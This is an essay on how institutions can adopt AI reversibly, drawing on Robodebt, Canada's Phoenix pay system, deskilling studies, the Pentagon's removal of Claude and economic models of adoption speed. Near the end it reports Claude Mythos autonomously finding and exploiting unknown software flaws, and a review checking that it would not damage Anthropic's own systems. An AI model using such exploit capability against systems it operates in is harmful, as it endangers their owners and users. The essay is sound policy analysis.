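The judge in that case, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* reports that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government could undo much of this financially. It reduced to zero every debt that was based on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). It also agreed to repay the A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, The Conversation reports. The interest averages less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

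The BBC's *Robodebt* describes how, by then, people had taken out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay within weeks. A refund years later doesn't return the car, or the job that someone needed the car to get to. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, heard evidence that the scheme was a factor in at least three suicides. Its head, Catherine Holmes, was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

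Even the compensation had to be corrected. After the commission revealed new evidence, Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the original settlement and approved another. SBS News reported, when the parties agreed to the new settlement, that it included A$475 million in compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains that the government then had to plan a law exempting the payments from tax and income tests, so that victims wouldn't lose part of the money again. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, although most of that appears to be debts it had no legal basis to claim.

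Ministers could have stopped the averaging on any day in those four years. Frontline staff warned that the scheme wasn't working, and officials ignored them. The National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* quotes the commission's finding that the deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases but "did not galvanise" the departments responsible. Being able to stop the scheme easily did little good because the people with the power to stop it weren't the ones it harmed.

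The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before it goes to collectors, and that staff not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. Both measures keep the decision reversible for the person facing the debt, because she can challenge it before she loses possessions such as her car.

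The commission also wanted to restore a six-year limit on recovering debts, which would take an option away from the agency. Claimants often need decisions that the office can't undo. Somebody who relies on a benefit award to sign a year's lease would be worse off if the office could reopen the award whenever its software improved. The interests of the office and its claimants can also diverge when the office waits. The director keeps her choices open while she studies the AI system, but people in the queue are spending their savings, and some will have fewer choices by the time she decides.

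### Asking the people affected

The draft code that the American Institute for Conservation published in 2025 gives a role to anyone whom a decision about cultural heritage is likely to affect. Conservators "should" act with the informed consent of the appropriate stakeholders. The draft uses the stricter word "shall" for consent to invasive analysis, such as removing a sample. After an accident or disaster, a conservator may act without consent only to reduce the risk of further damage, and must then report in writing and ask for consent.

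A benefits office can't ask every claimant for permission to change its software. Thousands of claimants would give different answers, and someone who needs the money for this month's rent isn't free to refuse. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more practical steps. An agency should consult advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and frontline staff while it designs new programmes. It should also explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Consultation is weaker than consent, because the office can hear objections and go ahead anyway. A claimant would have something closer to consent if she could insist that a caseworker decide her claim, without losing her place in the queue.

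### What the office can borrow

Re-treatability suits an institution well because many of its decisions have effects that nobody can undo, but the decisions themselves can stay open to correction. If the office discovers in two years that the AI system misread one employer's wage slips, it will need to find everyone affected, see what evidence the system used and decide those claims again. It can do this only if it has kept the evidence and recorded which version of the system made each decision.

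The conservators' draft code also calls for a written reason for any "intentional inaction". A director who decides to wait a year should likewise write down why, what she expects to learn and how many people will probably fall into debt in the meantime. The royal commission similarly recommended that when the social services department receives draft legal advice, somebody should have it finalised within three months or document the decision not to.

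Before she removes anything, the director should also find out what else would be lost and who would miss it. But she has no reason to revere original material as conservators do. A conservator protects a worn brushstroke because the painter made it, but who made the office's old forms and software is no reason to keep them. The director could scan the handwritten notes, check that the scans are legible and shred the paper, which no conservator would do to a drawing.

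## What makes AI hard to remove from an institution?

Before the director dismisses anyone, she needs to know what it would cost to withdraw the AI system later. In the earlier calculation, deploying the system reversibly was better than waiting only if this exit cost stayed below 25. She can't look the exit cost up, and it will probably rise each year the system runs, because the people and organisations around the system will adapt to it.

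AI can be hard to remove from an institution because of what social scientists call path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people who choose one after another between two technologies. Their preferences differ, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a caseworker rates the old way of deciding claims 5 points above the AI system, and each colleague who uses a method adds 1 point to it, because there is one more person to ask for help. She will choose the AI system once it has six more users than the old method. If nobody likes the old method more than she does, everyone who chooses after her will pick the AI system too. A few early enthusiasts can therefore determine which method the whole office uses, and it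 may be the worse one.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that public institutions are especially prone to getting stuck with bad arrangements. No competitor drives those arrangements out, politicians seldom plan past the next election, and lawmakers often write rules so that their successors will struggle to change them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people in markets stay stuck for long with a clearly worse technology, since anyone who offers a way out can make money from it. They may be right about the benefits office switching from one AI supplier to another, because suppliers will compete for its business, but nobody makes much money from helping it return to caseworkers.

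### Leaving a supplier

People often treat a sunk cost, such as an installation fee, as a reason to keep going. In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Over the first half of the season, buyers who had paid full price went to more plays, though everyone held the same tickets. A director who fought for an expensive AI system may keep it for a similar reason, and her successor may find it easier to drop.

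When an office replaces its caseworkers with an AI system, the supplier's contract can make the system expensive to remove. If the contract sets a minimum payment for five years, the office has to keep paying even after it switches the system off. The office's director can at least look up the amount, and the payments end with the contract. Her loss of bargaining power could last longer. Before she signs, she can compare the supplier's price with the cost of her own caseworkers. Once they are gone, the supplier can raise the price at renewal by almost as much as it would cost the office to stop using the system. A rival supplier would help with that, but a short notice period wouldn't help much.

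In 2026 the US government tried to quickly remove Anthropic as a supplier, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use* (Werner, 2026) reports that most of them had to stop immediately. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

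According to a court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most, by 2 September.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, as saying that swapping models was simple. But staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified material. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. She also worried that people who had learned by trial and error which of Claude's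 answers to double-check would keep looking for Claude's mistakes when the new model made different ones.

In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence, had moved months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (also published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A Korean account of the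 BBC's story attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). Removal therefore took about seven months from the order, roughly a month longer than the order allowed.

Some other agencies kept using Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to procurement records in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The Department of Energy's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, another Anthropic model.

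The courts then split over the government's orders. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the order to agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could go on excluding Claude under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

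The Pentagon's experience suggests that a rich institution can leave an AI supplier in well under a year, even during a war, if rivals are ready to take over. Michael said that military users preferred the replacements, though he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had a strong motive to say so. He also called it a mistake to rely on one model. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' AI, so its experience is weak evidence of how hard it would be to go back to working without any. Claude's role was also fairly limited. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and Pentagon officials said that it summarised documents and helped organise logistics data, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. A benefits office whose AI system decides every claim would have more to rebuild if it removed the system.

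### When the staff have gone

An office can lose its staff in a day but need years to replace them. Canada's Phoenix pay system is a clear example, although it did not use AI. The federal government launched Phoenix in early 2016 to pay about 290,000 employees, replacing a roughly 40-year-old system. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer people. According to reports by the Auditor General of Canada in 2017 and 2018, departments cut about 1,200 pay adviser jobs, and a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, took over the work with about 550 staff.

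The managers of the Phoenix pay project had removed some of the software's planned functions to stay within budget and cancelled a pilot with one department that would have tested whether the system was ready. After the launch, some employees received too much pay, some too little and some none. By mid-2017, about 150,000 employees were waiting for corrections, and the errors added up to more than C$500 million. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure". The government hired hundreds more pay staff, but many of the experienced advisers had retired or moved to other work, and newcomers needed training in dozens of collective agreements. In 2025, the government was still paying people through Phoenix while it prepared a replacement.

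The software and the staff cuts failed together, so it is hard to say how much damage each did. Fewer advisers might have been enough if the software had worked well, and 1,200 advisers might have caught many of its mistakes. But the cuts clearly made it harder to return to the old system, which needed people who knew how to run it.

Firms that replaced workers with AI have found it easier to undo the change. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank workers' union took the matter to a tribunal, saying calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were still needed and let the workers keep them. It could reverse the decision in weeks because the cuts were small and recent.

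Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further. It stopped hiring for a time, and in 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cutting costs had lowered quality, and that Klarna was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, which still handled most conversations, although reports often describe the company as abandoning AI. The part of its human service that it rebuilt involves work that a new recruit can learn fairly quickly. Neither company's experience shows what would happen if an office lost caseworkers who take years to train.

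An office can also lose experienced staff without dismissing any. Suppose the benefits office has 40 caseworkers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and stops hiring trainees because the AI system now does the simple claims that trainees used to learn on. After five years it has about 24 caseworkers left. If it then starts hiring again, and trainees need four years to learn to handle difficult appeals, it will be down to about 15 experienced caseworkers before the first replacement is ready. It can shorten the gap by recruiting from other offices, unless they have also stopped hiring trainees.

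Evidence is mixed on whether AI is already leading employers to hire fewer young people. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022, French employers had reduced permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, though total headcount had not clearly fallen. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI. A shortage of senior staff would appear only years after employers stopped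 hiring young people, so none of these studies could have detected one yet.

### When the staff stay but lose practice

Caseworkers who keep their jobs may still lose the ability to decide claims without AI. The best evidence on such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the tool after getting used to it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

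Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

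If the tool caused the drop in detection rates, skill can fade within months, even in people with decades of practice. But nobody had assigned doctors to work with or without the tool throughout, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest drops, which could partly be chance, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

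One result from the same study is hard to explain by lost skill alone. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Lost skill would lower the unaided rate, but the tool should have made up for at least some of that. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both the aided and unaided rates would fall. The difference between the aided and earlier rates was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it could also be chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of deskilling.

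A later trial from Norway measured what happens when doctors stop using the tool altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

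| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When the Polish doctors were tested without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who relies on the tool while she has it may recover once she knows that it isn't coming back. If so, a caseworker in the benefits office who occasionally works through a system failure might do worse than one who has permanently returned to unaided work.

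The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after the tool was removed, and doctors early in their careers normally improve with time, which could have hidden a decline. Most of the doctors had used the tool for only about 100 examinations. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it did not test anyone who had learned the job with AI from the start. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, though ordinary improvement could again have hidden a loss.

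Some job skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues used a simulator to test 16 airline pilots who had spent years flying highly automated aircraft. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and read the instruments, but they had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map. If caseworkers are similar, they will remember how to fill in the forms long after they have become slow to notice that a wage slip doesn't make sense. Pilots can restore their thinking skills in a simulator, and caseworkers could practise on old claims if the office has kept them.

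### Old software, old files and the old standard

The office can gradually lose the use of its old software without switching it off. Benefit rules change every year. If staff update only the AI system, after three years the old software will calculate payments under rules that no longer apply. Programmers could update it if somebody still understands the code, but the work grows with every change that was skipped. Destroyed records, such as handwritten notes on closed cases, can't be recovered. If an office keeps an AI system's summary of a medical report but throws away the report, it can no longer check the summary.

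The office can also lose its baseline for judging the AI system. In the first year, the director can compare the system's decisions with those of caseworkers who have never used it. A few years later, she may have no such caseworkers. Budzyń and colleagues raise this problem for medical trials. After the tool arrived, the detection rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, but the doctors' rate before it arrived was 28.4%. AI therefore seemed to raise detection only in comparison with the later unaided rate. If routine use made doctors worse at working unaided, trials that compare these doctors with aided ones would make AI look better than it is.

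If a misleading comparison swayed the director of the benefits office, she would keep a poor system because the system itself had made the alternative look worse. She can easily prevent this by measuring her caseworkers' error rate before the office starts using the system, but she can't measure that earlier rate afterward. The colonoscopy figures show how the wrong baseline could mislead her. It is unknown whether a wrong baseline has yet led any institution to keep a bad system.

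### Outsiders who depend on the system

Other organisations may start to rely on the AI system without telling anyone. A housing charity might use the office's risk scores to decide whom to visit first, and a neighbouring council might copy them into its own files. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Google engineers led by David Sculley called such users "undeclared consumers". The owner of a model doesn't know who they are, so it can't predict what will break when it changes or withdraws the model. Once the office had found everyone who used the scores, it could keep producing them by other means for a while.

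The Pentagon had the same trouble with users it did know about. Claude was built into Maven, which another company ran, and Maven was helping to choose and rank targets in Iran. In Capital Brief, McNamee reported that some defence contractors dropped Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, while the military kept using it until it could be replaced. A contractor whose engineers use Claude to write code can change supplier fairly easily, but the Pentagon couldn't switch Maven off in the middle of a campaign. The time an institution needs to withdraw a system therefore depends partly on what the least flexible user is doing with it.

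### Rules and expectations that adjust

If the AI system lets the benefits office decide claims in three days, legislators may make three days the legal limit. The finance ministry will cut the office's budget to match, and claimants will plan their rent around a quick answer. By then, returning to eight-week decisions would break the law and leave some claimants worse off than if the office had never sped up. To restore the old service, the office would have to train new caseworkers, legislators would have to amend the law to permit slower decisions, and the ministry would have to pay for more staff.

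Expectations can change faster than laws. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, one US official told Vincent about a new rule that the official's team had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force people to learn. But after a few years under this rule, the team will have no recent experience of producing work without AI, whichever company supplies the model. A single anecdote can't show how common such rules are, and it is still a prediction that laws and budgets will adjust in the same way.

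Public pressure can also make removal easier. People who learn that software has wrongly accused them of fraud may demand that the agency remove it, and agencies have often done so.

### Systems that institutions did remove

The largest collection of such cases is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University of 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled. The systems ranged from simple scoring tools to predictive models, in areas such as fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and the study covered both paused and permanently ended projects, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Some had failed to do what their owners wanted, and others had caused serious harm.

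In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Nari Johnson and colleagues analysed 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of harm it had done or might do. They found a common sequence, from discovery of the harm through publicity and negotiation to the decision to stop. Organisations often repeated phases. The cases include both algorithms in daily use and algorithms that never got past the design stage, which are easier to abandon.

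Amsterdam gave up a welfare-screening model called Smart Check at the pilot stage, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city had built the model to select welfare applications for closer review. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers adjusted the training data. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city ended the project after spending about half a million euros on it.

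Amsterdam couldn't recover that money, but it could drop the model with almost no further expense or disruption. Caseworkers had never stopped reviewing applications, no law or budget depended on the model, and no other agency was using its scores. The city had also compared the model fairly with its own staff, which gave it a clear reason to stop. Canada gave up the chance to get similar evidence when it cancelled the Phoenix pilot.

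Collections of cancelled systems can't show how often removal succeeds. Sixty-one cancellations would be most of the total if public bodies had adopted 70 systems, but only about 1% if they had adopted 6,000. The lists also omit systems that everyone agrees are bad but that an agency can't run without. They probably miss many of the easiest removals too, because journalists seldom write about an office that lets a dull piece of software lapse when the contract ends. A better study would list systems when they are adopted and follow all of them for ten years, recording each year whether anyone had tried to remove them.

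Such a study would help most with the kinds of lock-in that take longest to develop. Contracts, technical connections and the loss of existing staff have each made withdrawal slow or expensive in at least one case, although for staff the strongest case is Phoenix. The colonoscopy studies make short-term loss of skill plausible and suggest that people can regain it. Nobody has yet observed an institution trying to give up AI after ten years without trainees, under laws that assumed the AI would always be there.

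## How fast should an institution adopt AI?

Lock-in is a reason to adopt AI slowly, because doing so gives an institution more time to notice problems while it can still turn back. But the people it serves then wait longer for the benefits. Several economists have modelled this trade-off and disagree about the right speed, largely because they assume different things about how people discover that AI is doing harm.

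### When the harm may be permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but might prove disastrous, when nobody knows at first whether it will. If a disaster comes, only some of the sectors using the new technology can go back to the old one. As an example of a sector that can't, they give secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. They cite no evidence for this, but it could easily happen, because pupils would still have the models on their phones.

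In the model, a sector that tries the new technology and can switch back after a disaster loses nothing by having tried it. It loses only if a disaster strikes and it is stuck. It should therefore use the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g₀) + (D − N)/(r − g₁)].

N and O are a year's output with the new and old technologies, and D is the damage the new one does each year after a disaster. The product μλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology, where μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is roughly the chance that a harmful technology's disaster arrives in a given year, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck, because the sector gives up the old technology's output for good and suffers damage greater than the new technology's output. Dividing a growing yearly amount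 by the interest rate, r, minus its growth rate (g₀ for the old technology, g₁ for the new) gives its value today.

The benefits office can use a simpler version. Suppose AI would bring gains of 10 a year, and each year there is a 4% chance that a serious fault will be discovered. If one is, the office has an even chance of being unable to withdraw. Its yearly chance of getting stuck is therefore 2%, so it should go ahead only if the loss from being stuck would be less than 500. A fallback that halved the chance of getting stuck would raise that limit to 1,000.

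Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology over time, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a new technology is harmful, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt a new one that improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

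In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. In an example with a 4% interest rate, the old and new technologies start out equally productive, and a disaster at that point would do damage worth twice the sector's output. The expected loss from using the new technology for a year is about 0.6 of a year's output if it improves by 2.6% a year, and 2.75 times a year's output if it improves by 3.8%. The loss rises because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and in the model it keeps growing forever. Faster growth also makes the distant benefits so large that missing a few early years hardly matters. A disaster that people could clean up in ten years would justify much less delay.

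The advice also changes in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output. There, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

Acemoglu and Lensman expect firms left to themselves to adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. The same is true of a benefits office, which doesn't bear the harm when its claimants lose their homes. One remedy in the paper is for a regulator to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while firms in other sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

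The case for waiting depends on the assumption that society learns about a technology's harms equally fast however few people use it, which Fisher and Hanemann called independent learning. Gans (2025) drops that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* and finds that learning from real use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. A school district that waits can learn from other districts' exam results, but only if some of those districts adopt AI.

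### When next year's AI will be better

Tewari, who works at a venture investment firm that may have a financial stake in the subject, leaves disasters out of the model. Tewari models a more ordinary risk, that a company that installs AI today may soon find it outdated.

In the model, a company's surplus in each period is A × k × m. The quality of today's AI is m, the company's own ability to use AI is k, and A measures how much the work matters. The quality of AI in the next period, M, is uncertain, with an average of M̄. Full deployment costs I, which the company can't recover. The three choices are worth:

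- deploy: Akm − I + δA(k + d)[m + ρ(M̄ − m)]
- wait: δ × E[max(AkM − I, 0)]
- pilot: −p + δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

E is the average over the possible values of M, and δ discounts the next period's money. A company that deploys earns a surplus immediately, and the experience adds d to its ability. A company that waits learns M first and deploys only if doing so would be profitable, so waiting is never worth less than zero. A pilot costs p and earns nothing, but it adds ℓ to the company's ability before it makes the same decision.

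The parameter ρ is the share of future progress that an installed system captures. If ρ is 0, the system never improves after the company buys it. If ρ is 1, the company gets every improvement without paying for installation again. A benefits office has a high ρ if it can replace the model in its system while keeping its own records and tests. It has a low ρ if the supplier has built every form around how one model behaves.

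Faster progress can favour waiting. If people come to expect better AI next period, by the same amount in every scenario, a company that has waited gets all the extra improvement if it later deploys, while a company that has already deployed gets only a share ρ of it. With Tewari's numbers and a ρ of 0.2, faster progress favours waiting when the chance of deploying later is above 25%. With a ρ of 0.8, faster progress never favours waiting.

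Tewari chose the numbers below to illustrate the model, so they aren't estimates of what any company would earn. Today's AI has a quality of 1.

| Expected quality next period | ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

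With ρ at 0.2, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying, 0.15 to the value of waiting and 0.61 to the value of the pilot. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, as in Pindyck's formula. It also makes piloting more valuable, but doesn't change the value of deploying if the average stays the same.

A pilot is better than waiting when it adds more to the value of the later decision than it costs. The pilot in the table costs 0.12. It adds about 0.02 when the expected quality is 1.4, 0.22 when it is 1.8 and 0.69 when it is 2.4, so it is worth running only in the last two cases. The added value rises with expected quality because knowing how to use AI is worth more when better AI is coming.

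Deploying at once can still be best if the system captures a large enough share of future progress, ρ. With the same numbers, ρ must be at least about 66% when the expected quality is 1.4, 48% when it is 1.8 and 73% when it is 2.4. The requirement falls at first because there is more progress to capture, then rises because the pilot becomes very valuable.

A company should therefore use a pilot to learn things it will still need when the model changes. The benefits office could collect 500 old claims, have experienced caseworkers agree on the right decision for each, and use the claims and decisions to test any supplier's system. If its staff spend the pilot learning one product's menus, they will have to start again with the next product.

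There is some evidence that k matters. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms that had invested in earlier technology, such as tools for remote work, were more likely to adopt generative AI when their work was suited to it. The study inferred adoption from job advertisements, which show what skills a firm wants but not whether the AI was useful.

Tewari's model includes only the company's own surplus, so it leaves out a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses unless the office chooses to count her. Competition appears only as a fixed cost that the company can subtract from the value of delay, and no rivals respond to its actions. The model also assumes that the lessons of a pilot are known in advance, so a company can learn to use AI better but can't learn from a pilot that the system is worse than its staff, which is what Amsterdam learned about its welfare model.

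### Test first, then approve or withdraw

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) includes both harm to outsiders and the chance of bad news. In its model, a company has built an AI system that people will pay to use but that may hurt everyone, for example by polarising voters. The company is more optimistic about this than the public. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator should let the company release the system to everyone. If it is high, the regulator should allow a test on a limited number of users, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal.

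Economists often prefer to tax harm and let companies decide how much to release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when the regulator can't observe how optimistic a company is. A company that expects little harm also expects to pay little tax, so it releases too much. The regulator could charge optimists more, but then every company would pretend to be a pessimist.

The regulator also has to decide how big the test should be. In the model, the chance that a test reveals anything is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number needed to be certain of revealing something, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and κ is 10,000, a test on 100 users has a 10% chance of revealing something and a test on 2,500 users has a 50% chance. Each additional user adds less information than the one before but just as much expected harm, so the best test may have far fewer than κ users.

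In the model, a test that reveals nothing leaves the regulator as worried as before, so the regulator refuses approval. An office could easily mistake the same result for good news. This mistake is most tempting when κ is large, because a small test will then nearly always reveal nothing. If κ were a million, the test on 2,500 people would have only a 5% chance of revealing anything.

The rule also depends on the company being able to reverse the first release completely. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a system withdrawn after the test does no further harm. That would be roughly true of an AI system that drafts letters for a caseworker to check, but false of one that refuses claims, because some claimants would lose their homes during the test.

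An institution can also change an AI system after approving it, without withdrawing it. In a November 2025 model of product releases, Buhai distinguishes patches, which a firm can reverse, from pivots, which are costly. If the AI system misreads one employer's wage slips, the benefits office can patch it with a new rule, and remove the rule if it makes things worse. If the system can't handle disability claims, the office may need a different supplier and months of retraining. The director can start sooner if she expects mostly faults that the office can patch, as long as someone is looking for them.

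### The staged release of Claude Mythos

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. They now have an example in Anthropic, which restricted access to a new model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company's staff began using an early version on 24 February. Before widespread internal use, Anthropic had held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make the model generally available. It offered access to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity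 only. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model next.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics, an older, weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. A small group of partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

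This is a clear case of staged deployment, but it only partly fits the economists' model. Anthropic's main stated reason for the restriction was to give defenders priority. A partner that fixes a flaw in April is safer in June even if nobody has learned anything new about the AI model. Anthropic also planned to learn from the restricted release and use its findings in later ones, and it reports finding problems in its own safety processes after its staff had started using the model.

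Anthropic, rather than a regulator, also decided how large the test should be and when it should end, although it would earn more from a general release. In the economists' model, a company in that position tends to test on too many people and release too readily. Outsiders cannot tell whether nine weeks was the right length, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with an unrestricted model in April.

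An institution could still copy the order in which Anthropic gave people access to the model. Its own staff came first, then specialists who had a lot to gain from the model and knew its dangers, and then the public. A benefits office could first let caseworkers use an AI system on closed claims, then on live claims that they check, and only then let the system send decisions to claimants.

### What sets the pace

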